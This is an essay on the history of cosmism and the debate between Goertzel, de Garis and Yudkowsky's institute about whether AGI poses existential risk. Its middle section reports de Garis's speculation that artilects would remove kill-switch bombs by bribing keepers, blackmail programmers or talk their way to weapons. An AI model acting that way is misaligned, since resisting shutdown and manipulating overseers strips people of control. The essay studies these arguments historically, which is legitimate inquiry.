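# Cosmist AGI developers and the case against AI existential-risk concern

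## Cosmism, AGI and existential risk: the background

Modern cosmism is the philosophy that minds should merge with technology, outgrow the human body and spread through the cosmos. Some of its best-known advocates build, or have tried to build, the machines that would make this possible. Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist, heads SingularityNET, a project to run AI on a network without a central owner. He wrote cosmism's main text, *A Cosmist Manifesto*, in 2010. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, had already used "Cosmist" for people who want to build "artilects", his name for godlike machine intelligences.

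Goertzel grants that such a machine could kill everyone but denies that anyone has shown this to be likely, whereas de Garis expects a catastrophe and favors building the machines anyway. Their main opponents are researchers who think that advanced AI will probably end humanity unless its builders first work out how to make it safe. The most prominent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), known since 2013 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Goertzel and Yudkowsky moved in the same small circle for roughly a decade, and Goertzel held a title at Yudkowsky's institute for part of that time.

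### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across as broad a range of domains as humans can. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many disasters don't meet this definition. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel described a borderline case to the podcaster Liron Shapira, in which somebody connects an AI coding tool to the US military's weapons systems and faulty code sets them off. This would not require superintelligence, and Goertzel was unsure whether to class it as an existential risk or as a risk of killing a large part of the world's population.

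A hard takeoff is a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. An AGI good enough at engineering rewrites its own source code and designs better hardware for itself, and the improved system then does the same work better and faster. People in the field also call this "foom", a word that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson made familiar when they debated the idea in 2008. How fast the jump would be is a separate question from when it would start. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected human-level AI by 2029 but put the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, in 2045. Goertzel accepted the 2029 date but told Kurzweil that sixteen more years was too long. Speed matters to the argument about safety because a slow takeoff would give people time to notice and correct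 a flaw in the system's goals, while a hard takeoff might not.

### Russian and modern cosmism

Cosmism takes its name from a Russian tradition. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian, taught that humanity's task was to conquer death and use science to bring back everyone who had ever lived. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer, worked on the settlement of space. Giulio Prisco (2015), in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, credits Fedorov's ideas with inspiring Russian scientists and giving the Russian space programme a mystique. Prisco, a writer who restated cosmism with Goertzel around 2010, calls the Russian version explicitly religious and stresses how much of it survives in the modern one, above all the hope of resurrecting the dead by technology. Goertzel's version is looser. In a summary that Prisco endorses, Goertzel and two co-authors describe cosmism as a "philosophically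 laid-back version of transhumanism", the wider movement to improve human beings through technology. They add that cosmists need not commit to AGI, or to copying minds into computers, as the best way forward. On this definition a person could be a cosmist and still want AGI research to stop, which de Garis's use of the word rules out.

### The Extropians and SL4

Goertzel and Yudkowsky met through the Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian transhumanists who gathered on an email list in the 1990s. Nearly all of them were optimistic about technology. They coined the word "extropy" for the opposite of entropy, meaning growth and expansion towards abundance. *a double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members.

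Most of what we know about Goertzel's part in the group comes from Goertzel himself. He told Shapira that the politics annoyed him, since he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist" among right-wing libertarians, but that he had nowhere else to go. On the list he could argue about how to build AGI, whether a mind copied into a computer would still be the same person, and whether long life would come from DNA repair or from tiny robots in the blood. He and Yudkowsky were both in the group, and John Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, remembers sharing a mailing list with them in the late 1990s.

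Goertzel also recalls a philosophical split on the list. One group expected humans to stay in charge. People might stop dying, fly like Superman and gain some IQ points, but they would still be human. A smaller group, perhaps a tenth of the list by his estimate, thought it obvious that human intelligence is far below the limit that physics allows. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both belonged to this smaller group.

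Goertzel gave Shapira two grounds for the belief. The first is that evolution does not push a trait to its physical limit. Cheetahs run very fast, but nobody thinks they are the fastest possible runners, and Goertzel sees no reason why the human brain should be an exception. The second is a calculation from physics that a given amount of matter and energy could store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does. De Garis, who was exchanging emails with Goertzel at the time, held that once engineers can compute at scales far below the atom, a grain of sand could hold a quadrillion times the intelligence of the human species.

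This argument makes it very hard to believe that humans are the cleverest things physics permits. But the capacity to process information is not the same as intelligence, which Goertzel concedes is less well defined than speed. The argument also has no bearing on how soon anyone could build a cleverer mind or what it would want, so someone who accepts it could still agree with either Goertzel or Yudkowsky about existential risk.

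People who took it for granted that intelligence could far exceed the human level had their own mailing list, SL4. The name is short for Shock Level Four and comes from Yudkowsky's ranking of ideas about the future by how far they lay beyond what a listener was used to. He wrote that an idea one level up produces enthusiasm, one three levels up produces fear, and one four levels up "can get you burned at the stake". SL4 was for people whom nothing shocked. According to Goertzel, its members could easily imagine a superintelligence being roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond an amoeba.

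SL4 began slightly later than the late-1990s mailing lists with which it is often grouped. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on Timelines, dates its first email to 6 February 2000. Rice dates the launch of an earlier list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about, to 11 March 1999. That looks like a slip, because Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced the list to the Extropians on 5 April and gave 11 April as the opening day. The break with the Extropians was friendly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, told subscribers that the Extropy Institute was lending its server for SL4's first live chat that February. He warned them that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and that advanced subjects were preferred to going over the basics again.

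One of those subjects was the danger of AGI. A former subscriber, writing about two decades later in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembers a long argument over whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The subscriber eventually agreed with him and notes that some people never have. Goertzel remembers that Yudkowsky worried less in those days, because he thought that he alone knew how to build a superintelligence that would be good. The two recollections are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have thought both that AGI was dangerous in general and that he had the remedy.

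### 2000–2010: Webmind, SIAI and OpenCog

SIAI began in that spirit, aiming to build AGI, though it later became the best-known source of warnings about it. Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines, its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital F, to mean an AI whose design makes it good for people.

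Goertzel's New York company, Webmind, was already working on AGI alongside commercial products. It had more than 120 staff, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. Goertzel writes in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited the company in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop working on AGI or, failing that, to think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel Flare, a new programming language he was developing to create AGI.

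The story of the visit depends on Goertzel's own account. Timelines has no entry for it, though Rice follows Yudkowsky's publications of that year almost month by month. The detail about Flare is plausible. SIAI announced the formal start of work on the language in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, so Goertzel would have seen an early version.

Goertzel thinks the episode was an early instance of a decades-long contradiction, with Yudkowsky swinging between "only I can build safe AGI" and "anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone". That seems too harsh, at least for 2000. If an AGI is safe only when somebody has designed it to be, Yudkowsky could consistently ask a company without such a design to stop while he worked on his own. His view of the problem did change, though. According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human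 morality. As the problem came to look harder, he had less reason to trust anyone's solution.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky worked together despite the disagreement. Goertzel edited the collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he dates to 2005 and credits with popularizing the term. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on how to engineer a mind and make it safe. He had announced a draft of the chapter, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", on SL4 in April 2002.

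In 2007 SIAI broadened its official purpose. It still aimed to develop AGI that was "safe, stable and self-modifying", but also to support new research and foster a community of researchers around AGI and its safety. OpenCog fitted this broader purpose, as an open-source project to give scientists and programmers a common platform for building AGI. It was based on software that Goertzel's next company, Novamente, had written between 2001 and 2007. In an October 2010 essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished, Goertzel wrote that SIAI and Novamente had provided the project's seed funding in 2008.

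On this point, independent evidence supports his account. OpenCog's home page from early 2009, *The Open Cognition Project*, lists SIAI as a founding sponsor and a major source of funds, and records that SIAI paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time AI developer from January 2008. It gives the project's long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", and includes tools for safety as part of the work. So for a time Yudkowsky's institute paid programmers to help speed up the development of AGI, using a design that was not its own.

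Under this arrangement, Goertzel held the title of director of research at SIAI, and readers who don't know the title's history can easily take him for a former insider who changed sides. In 2010 he said that he had never directed any research at SIAI apart from OpenCog, and that other people had always run the rest. Timelines, drawing on the institute's own history page, also describes his work there as limited to OpenCog, but the Lifeboat Foundation biography describes him as responsible for directing the whole research division. Goertzel had good reason in 2010 to play down his part in an institute he was criticising, but the institute's version matches his, so the biography probably describes his formal role rather than the work he did.

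His dates are less reliable. In the later essay he puts the post in the "early aughts", but Timelines has him starting in 2007 and stepping down in 2010, and *ben goertzel*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, places the title in 2008. SIAI was still using the title in October 2009. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by an outside reviewer, Brandon Reinhart, reproduces a list of the institute's activities that includes two talks from that month's Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference. The list has "SIAI Director of Research Ben Goertzel" speaking on virtual pets, robot children and other pathways to beneficial AGI, and "SIAI Research Fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky" speaking on cognitive biases and giant risks.

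Tyler Emerson, the executive director under whom SIAI had backed OpenCog, left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar took over as president. SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel had no SIAI research left to direct, and after some delay he gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser. In an essay of October 2010 he described the parting as amicable and continued to praise the Summits, but he also attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

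The two camps have argued ever since, but since 2023 some critics have treated them as one camp under the label TESCREAL, which groups cosmism with Yudkowsky's rationalism and several related movements. The two camps do agree on a lot. When Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, asked Goertzel whether a superintelligence could kill everybody, Goertzel said "Sure" and added that an AI less intelligent than a human could do it too. Shapira then asked whether it would, and on that they disagreed. How did people who started with the same picture of machine intelligence, on the same mailing lists, reach opposite views of its danger?

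## 1989–2010: two versions of modern cosmism

Cosmists also disagreed among themselves about the danger. De Garis expected the attempt to build artilects to cause a war that would kill billions of people. His friend Goertzel hoped that people could choose whether to grow into the new minds or stay human.

### De Garis's artilects

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He worried about a machine intelligent enough to experiment on its own design and keep the changes that worked, until it regarded people as we regard mice. He did not object to obedient machines, which he expected engineers to build.

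Such a machine needs a standard for deciding whether a change is an improvement. It can judge its lower-level parts by its top-level goals, but it has no higher goals by which to judge those. In evolution the standard is survival, and de Garis thought that artilects might have no alternative. A random change could then erase any sympathy for people that the designers had built in, and artilects short of materials might decide to remove the species that consumed the most. He therefore dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He thought they might hold for a fixed machine, but not for one that alters itself at random to see what happens. He did not consider that a machine might prefer to keep its goals unchanged.

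De Garis later estimated how far artilects could surpass us, first in a book, *The Artilect War* (2001), and then in a short paper of the same title for the 2008 AGI conference, which condensed the book's argument. The paper's calculation starts with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to roughly 10⁴ others. Each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, so the brain handles some 10¹⁶ bits a second. De Garis then extended Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom could store one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld object has around 10²⁴ atoms, and if each can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object processes about 10³⁹ bits a second. De Garis rounded this up to 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits a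 second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

These figures are very rough limits on what matter might do. In 2001 de Garis had given the asteroid at least 10⁵⁵ bits a second, a thousand times more. Ordinary circuits packed that tightly would destroy themselves with their own heat, so he relied on reversible computing, which erases no information and in principle need not give off heat. One-bit-per-atom memory had not reached the market by the end of 2020. But the argument is weakest in the step from speed to intelligence. De Garis admitted that the best supercomputers of 2008 already came close to the brain's processing rate and were nowhere near intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscientists with molecule-sized tools to find out what was missing. His arithmetic at most describes the hardware of artilects, yet he also announced that it proved they would have mental capacities trillions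 of trillions of times ours.

### From a dispute to a war

The 1989 essay divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras", who want to stop them. De Garis later renamed the Terras "Terrans" and, by 2008, had added "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. In 2001 he had mostly counted such people as Cosmists, because even a cubic millimeter of the new computing matter would do almost all the thinking in any brain that contained it. He wrote that a Terran would see such a person as an "artilect in human disguise".

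De Garis gives the Cosmists three kinds of argument: human concerns look petty beside a universe billions of years old, building gods would satisfy a religious impulse without superstition, and nothing can stop human curiosity or the industries and armies that benefit from clever machines. The Terrans reply that artilects might come to see people as pests. They argue that artilects will be too complex to design, so engineers will have to evolve them by trial and selection, and nobody will be able to predict how they behave. They also find it outrageous that Cosmists would risk the lives of people who never agreed to the experiment.

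In de Garis's scenario, the path to war begins with household robots. Neuroscientists work out how the brain produces intelligence, engineers copy the results, and the artificial-brain industry becomes the largest in the world. The robots get cleverer every year, and their owners start to ask where this will end. By then the industry is hard to stop, because too many jobs depend on it and neither the United States nor China will let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. In the 2001 version, something then goes badly wrong, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a network of artilects blackmailing its programmers. The public demands a ban, but countries whose economies depend on making artificial brains resist it, and determined Cosmists go underground or emigrate.

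Political parties form around the question, and extremists murder company heads and burn down robot factories. Once advanced artilects or Cyborgs exist, humans will have no chance of defeating them, so the Terrans must strike before then. De Garis imagines them seizing a world government and setting out to kill every Cosmist and Cyborg. The Cosmists have foreseen this and armed themselves. In the 2001 book, they have also founded a secret colony of a few hundred people on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, with weapons that could kill most of the people on Earth. De Garis called these details speculation, and he thought many other routes would lead to the same outcome.

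The argument for a first strike is sound as far as it goes, since a side that expects to be helpless later has a reason to fight now. The predicted death toll is much less well supported. De Garis got his "gigadeath" by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths grew fifty- to a hundredfold in about 130 years, and the same growth over another 130 years would produce billions of deaths by the 2070s. But the graph includes only three wars. It leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which probably killed about as many people as the First World War, and every war since 1945, all of them far smaller than the Second World War.

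De Garis's forecast of a war between humans assumes a slow takeoff. He conceded that if artilects went from their first signs of intelligence to explosive growth within a few years, nobody would have time to organize a debate or a war. He expected this growth to take decades. Although a slow takeoff would normally be considered good for safety, De Garis thought people would use the extra time to arm.

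### Science fiction and kill switches

Many of the people who wrote to de Garis found this absurd, and he printed some of their letters with his replies in the 2001 book. One correspondent compared the scenario to "bad science fiction like the 'Terminator' movies" and pointed out that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis replied that people kill cows, pigs and mosquitoes without a second thought, and that the Terrans would have to trust artilects never to see people the same way.

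Others suggested safeguards. One man wanted a bomb in every artilect. De Garis answered that a machine that knew about the bomb would have every reason to get rid of it, perhaps by offering its keeper a cure for cancer in exchange, and that a network could have no single off switch. Another correspondent, who wrote AI software, saw no danger so long as nobody gave the machines control of missiles. De Garis thought an artilect could talk or bribe its way to whatever it needed. He also rejected built-in respect for humanity, because engineers who evolve a system by trial and error don't understand its inner workings. The leading AI systems of the 2020s were made differently, by adjusting a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors, but their builders don't fully understand their inner workings either.

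These replies make a fair case that nobody could rule out extermination, but they don't show that people would go to war over it. De Garis's argument for war also depends on his claim that Terran leaders will accept no risk at all to the species. But governments have lived since the 1950s with nuclear arsenals that might end civilization, and none has started a world war to remove them. Goertzel reports a different objection from Kurzweil, that a war between supporters and opponents of advanced technology would be very short because the supporters would have far better weapons. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) saw some truth in this but thought the opponents might find allies with advanced weapons of their own.

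### Why de Garis sided with the artilects

For about ten years, de Garis presented both cases without choosing between them. Friends then told him it was hypocritical to demand a choice from humanity and not make one himself, and he declared that he was a Cosmist at heart.

De Garis explains the choice with a story. An alien with godlike powers visits Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and people never appear, and Beethoven's Ninth is never written. De Garis asks whether that would be a tragedy and expects us to say yes, although the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria". By the same reasoning, deciding never to build artilects would deprive the universe of things as far beyond us as Beethoven is beyond a microbe.

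The story gives us a reason to care about minds other than our own. It gives much less reason to accept our extinction for their sake, since bacteria still exist in vast numbers and never had plans or feared for their children. De Garis also has his most fanatical Cosmists value one artilect as much as trillions of trillions of humans. That ratio resembles his figures for processing speed, but he never explains why worth should grow in proportion to bits per second.

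Cosmism also appealed to de Garis emotionally. He despised traditional religion but felt its pull more strongly as he grew older and his friends died. He saw cosmism as a "scientist's religion", with a god he could believe in and might help to build. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that de Garis, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had carried over the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel trapped in a fallen world and await a new one where they will live in purified bodies.

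Much of this fits de Garis's forecast, which has two irreconcilable camps, a final war and a god at the end. The promise of salvation fits less well, because his Cosmists may die with everyone else. A forecast can resemble scripture and still be right, but Geraci's reading is a good reason to examine the most dramatic steps in de Garis's story closely, above all the extrapolated death toll.

De Garis had chosen his side but remained torn. He called himself privately Cosmist but "publicly" Terran, because he wanted to warn people while they could still stop the Cosmists. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. When a newsletter mocked him for warning about his own inventions, he answered that he carried on because he was ultimately a Cosmist. He added that the people who build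 artificial brains see the danger first and ought to warn everyone else, and that he did not expect the research to stop. He denied being the kind of Cosmist who would calmly trade a billion lives for one artilect. Asked whether he would go on if he were certain that billions would die, he wrote that his cold side would but his human side found the idea repulsive, and he did not resolve the conflict.

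De Garis's audiences were divided too, which made him gloomier about the conflict he predicted. At the end of his talks, he asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but he reports that usually 40 to 60 percent did. He gives no counts, and people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public. De Garis believed that most people would side with the Terrans once the machines were real.

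### Goertzel's manifesto and Prisco's ten convictions

Goertzel, by contrast, complained that none of the many books he knew about advanced technology explained, at a fundamental level, what it would mean for minds, selves and societies. In mid-2009 he set out to write a few pages of notes, and after several 18-hour days he had the first draft of a book. He defines cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. He treats every belief as open to revision and says that nobody can prove the philosophy correct. He chose the name for want of a better one, because "Transhumanism" kept humanity at the center and "Singularitarianism" tied him to an event that might not happen.

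The book opens with ten convictions, most of them the work of Giulio Prisco. Prisco had posted a "mini-manifesto" to the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a small futurist group, and Goertzel edited and slightly extended it. In brief, the ten are:

1. Humans will merge with technology. Some will remain human with many more options, and others will become new kinds of intelligence.
2. We will build sentient AI and learn to copy minds into computers, so that people who choose this can live indefinitely.
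3. We will spread to the stars, and meet and merge with other species there.
4. We will create virtual worlds in which sentient beings can live.
5. We will learn to engineer space and time.
6. Science will then deliver most of what religions promise, and one day bring back the dead by "copying them to the future".
7. Intelligence will shape the cosmos more than anything else does, and will steer it on purpose.
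8. Technology will drastically reduce scarcity, and new forms of self-regulation will keep runaway mind-creation from using up the universe's resources.
9. New ethical systems will emerge, based partly on spreading joy, growth and freedom.
10. All of this will make life far deeper and better for humans and their successors.

These convictions are far too confident if read as predictions. Prisco told Goertzel that "will" expresses intention and not inevitability: "we want to do this, we are confident that we can do it". This reading helps with the second conviction, which people can work towards. It helps less with the third, which depends on other species existing, or with the tenth, which says how well everything turns out. The sixth is Fedorov's old hope of raising the dead. The only danger on the list is that minds might multiply until they exhaust the cosmos, and there is no mention that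 building AGI might kill people.

### Panpsychism, joy, growth and choice

Goertzel adds 27 principles of his own to Prisco's ten. He considers Prisco's almost obvious to anyone with the right mindset, but doubts that anyone except himself will ever accept all 27 of his.

The first principle is panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness. Goertzel builds on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who sorted reality into First (pure being), Second (one thing reacting to another) and Third (relationship). Raw awareness belongs to First, where a person and a rock are both "sparks of raw awareness". They differ greatly in Third, because a person contains a far more complex network of patterns. The second principle is that the universe as a whole probably has a mind, which we can understand about as well as a bacterium in the gut understands its host.

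In later principles, Goertzel regards the self as a construct that the mind mistakes for something more solid. He also thinks goals are mostly a way for an observer to model what a system does, so the goals a mind explicitly adopts may matter less than the ones it actually pursues. He believes we are probably able to create minds far beyond our own, "in effect to build 'gods'", and may be able to become gods ourselves.

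Goertzel's three highest values are growth, joy and choice. Growth is the creation of new patterns from old ones, with enough continuity that the old ones develop rather than vanish. Joy is the feeling of separate things coming together into greater unity. Choice requires individuals who decide. Goertzel observes that a cosmos without individuals could still have growth and joy, so choice is the only one of the three that protects particular individuals.

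Panpsychism does not seem to help anyone act on these values. Goertzel wanted a philosophy that gives concrete guidance, but if everything is aware, we can't use awareness to decide whom to protect. When he discusses whether to eat fish, he asks how much a fish experiences and whether it has reflective consciousness, and someone who thinks rocks feel nothing would ask the same questions. The practical guidance comes entirely from complexity and reflection, which belong to Third. His argument for panpsychism is also weak. He calls it the only view of awareness free of complex contradictions, but philosophers have long pressed panpsychists to explain how tiny awarenesses could add up to one mind. He adds that it is obviously true to minds in the right state of consciousness, but that won't persuade anyone who hasn't been in such a state.

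### War, survival and the right to stay human

Goertzel quotes a definition of de Garis's cosmism and finds it "generally harmonious" with his own. They agree on more than their different moods suggest, but disagree about what people will do to one another and what people are entitled to.

De Garis and Goertzel differed mainly in tone about the risk that AI would exterminate humanity, and neither gave a probability. De Garis was almost certain that the war between humans would happen, but much less sure that artilects would exterminate humanity. In one reply to critics he allowed that the chance "may be remote", but he insisted that nobody could exclude it. Goertzel thought it very difficult to assess the risks of technologies that did not yet exist, and he listed "whether we have any descendants at all" among the things that might be settled in the next decades. Both also wondered whether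 the galaxy seems so quiet because civilizations tend to destroy themselves at about this stage.

Goertzel and de Garis disagree about the war. Goertzel could not rule out violence between people who wanted to grow into the cosmos and people who wanted to preserve humanity as it is, but he thought the conflict would almost surely become obsolete. His favorite approach to moral problems is to "Obsolete the dilemma!" Better birth control, for example, makes the dilemma of abortion rarer, and lab-grown meat would spare us the choice between eating steak and sparing the cow. De Garis had considered a solution of this kind, in which everybody becomes a Cyborg and no Terrans remain, but had rejected it because people would never all change at the same speed.

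De Garis has the better argument on this point. Goertzel's method works when a new technology can give each side what it wants, as laboratory meat does for meat eaters and animals. But the Cosmists want to build artilects and the Terrans want a world without them, so no technology can satisfy both.

The cheerful Goertzel comes surprisingly close to the gloomy de Garis on the worth of human survival. Goertzel asks us to choose between a static, depressing, fascist world run by humans and a joyful, growing, free world with no humans in it. He thinks a Cosmist must obviously choose the second. In his view, humans have value as sentient beings and complex patterns but no unique importance, and if their survival "violently contradicted higher, broader values, then the values would win". The example is loaded, since few people would want to live in the fascist world either. Goertzel doesn't say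 how he would choose between a decent human world and a slightly more joyful one without us, which would be a harder test.

He thought that such a conflict was extremely unlikely, because humans would be too weak beside the new minds to get in the way of anyone's joy or growth. But people that weak would also be unable to defend themselves against a superintelligence, so their survival would depend entirely on its goals. When someone asked Goertzel whether he would stop work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he replied that a path leading to necessary mass destruction was probably a poor one and that a better path could be found. De Garis gave an uglier answer to a similar question, but unlike Goertzel he accepted the premise.

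Goertzel is much clearer that nobody should be forced to change. He says abolishing humans by force would violate choice, and people who want to remain "legacy humans" may do so if they don't diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. He still expected most people to transform themselves, and recognized that the attraction might be strong. In one of his scenarios, people and machines form a "global brain" that anyone may decline to join. Nearly everyone joins because it is so convenient, and it then influences everything they do.

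De Garis's Cosmists don't want to convert anyone. They want to build artilects as separate beings, and de Garis wanted the public to decide beforehand whether to allow it. But he also foresaw that Cosmists might go ahead in secret if the public said no. Goertzel's principle doesn't deal with that case. It protects a woman who refuses to have her mind copied into a computer, but it doesn't cover whether her neighbors may build a machine that could kill her. De Garis had already attributed that complaint to the Terrans. He portrays Cosmists less favorably than Goertzel does, but he addresses the question of consent more directly.

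### Children and gods

De Garis and Goertzel also wanted to build different things. De Garis once imagined turning himself into an artilect the size of an asteroid. He concluded that his old self would be lost in the new one, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child. Goertzel also worried about losing the self, but he thought a mind would survive if it changed gradually enough to feel itself continuing, and that some people might accept slower growth for that reason. He therefore wanted several technologies at once, including AGI, brain-computer interfaces, and mind uploading.

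He planned to build AGI by combining several learning methods in one program, each suited to a different kind of memory. The program would control a robot or a body in a virtual world, and people would teach it as they teach a child, but it would keep developing past the adult human level. He thought superhuman AGI might arrive within a few decades, conceivably within one, and would almost certainly arrive this century. Early on, people would understand it fairly well. Later it would improve itself in ways they could not follow, and its intelligence would be so far beyond theirs that they could not predict its behavior. He still thought it worth creating, partly because it might cure disease and end poverty, and partly because existing would be good for the minds themselves.

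Goertzel and de Garis both started from the fact that rival groups, many of them military, are already developing dangerous technologies without any coordination. De Garis concluded that nobody could stop the artilects, while Goertzel concluded that well-meaning people should move quickly, before others build something worse. Goertzel called his argument strong but not unassailable. Its weakness is that every group can think it is the well-meaning one, so they all hurry.

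Goertzel was inconsistent about how much care building AGI required. In his chapter on AGI, he writes that Cosmists should manage the risks of growth intelligently rather than avoid them out of fear: "Design it with proper values in mind, then bring it on". Seventy pages later, he says that people don't yet understand the balance of risks and benefits in building a god, and that they need to study it much more before they will know whether or when building one is best. The second passage could have appeared in a publication from Yudkowsky's institute. But Goertzel doesn't explain how anyone would give a machine proper values or check that it had them, and by October 2010 he was arguing against people who wanted proof that AGI would be safe before anyone built it.

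## 2010: Goertzel's argument against the "Scary Idea"

In autumn 2010, Goertzel described his current AGI project on his blog, and readers influenced by SIAI protested in the comments. Several wrote that building an AGI without proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and that they hoped his work on OpenCog would fail. One compared it to the Holocaust. Other people emailed to ask where he disagreed with the institute, and on 29 October he answered in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

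Goertzel defines the Scary Idea as the claim that, if researchers keep working towards AGI before anyone has a "provably non-dangerous" design, humanity is "highly likely" to come to an "involuntary" end. "Involuntary" matters because a cosmist would not mourn a future in which all humans had chosen to become something else. The phrase "highly likely" is even more important, but later in the essay he replaces it with "almost sure to kill us all" when describing an unproven AGI, which makes the claim stronger and easier to reject.

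Goertzel concedes that advanced AGI carries significant risks and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He thinks that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI (AI built for one kind of task) could do the same, and that AGI might help protect people from them.

### The argument he reconstructed

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found the argument set out clearly. He therefore assembled it himself from what people around SIAI had told him or posted online, and warned that he was not quoting any of them. His reconstruction has four premises:

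1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. It might ignore us, or use our molecules for something else.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, because it is likely to drift quickly into something with little or no respect for ours.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
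4. A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved friendly is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agrees that someone who accepts all four claims has good reason to believe the Scary Idea. He finds the claim about random minds fairly plausible and disagrees with the rest.

Within two days, LessWrong readers were arguing about the essay in *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a thread opened by a user called ciphergoth. One reader found it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what the site had been publishing all along. Another asked for a single link to a well-structured statement of the case. The best candidate was a 44-page chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, but a reader who went through it could not find the argument there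 and concluded on 31 October that no such document existed. The next day, a user called XiXiDu posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a list that included the likelihood of an intelligence explosion rather than gradual development, and an analysis of the harm that slowing down research might do.

Goertzel's complaint was fair, because the parts of SIAI's argument were scattered over many essays and nobody in the thread could point to a place where SIAI had put them together and attached probabilities. This is a reason to withhold belief, though the argument could still be right.

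### Would a random mind be friendly?

Goertzel suggests that a mind that is intelligent enough about the real world may come to feel connected with the universe, and so become reluctant to crush other sentient beings. He is no more certain of this than of its opposite.

A reader in the LessWrong thread went much further and argued that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy. In the reader's view, an AGI that destroyed humanity would give up the gains from cooperating with us indefinitely, and a really intelligent machine would not be so shortsighted. Someone asked how much empathy the reader felt for *E. coli* bacteria. The reader answered "zero" because bacteria have nothing to offer in a partnership, but a superintelligence might see humans the same way.

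Another reader raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade, because nobody can do everything at once. Those who replied identified two assumptions behind the principle. The machine must gain more from trading with humans than it loses, and it may not if it has to wait for our slow answers. It must also be unable to take its trading partners apart and build better ones from the material, which is generally true of human traders but might not be true of a superintelligence.

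A commenter on Hanson's blog gave a more general reply to the hope that intelligence brings kindness. The commenter pointed out that even a pocket calculator keeps the problem it has to solve separate from the machinery that solves it, and saw no barrier to making the machinery vastly more powerful while leaving the goal open. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The calculator example is a good answer to the reader who thought intelligence required empathy, but a weaker one to Goertzel, who suggested only that the two might tend to go together.

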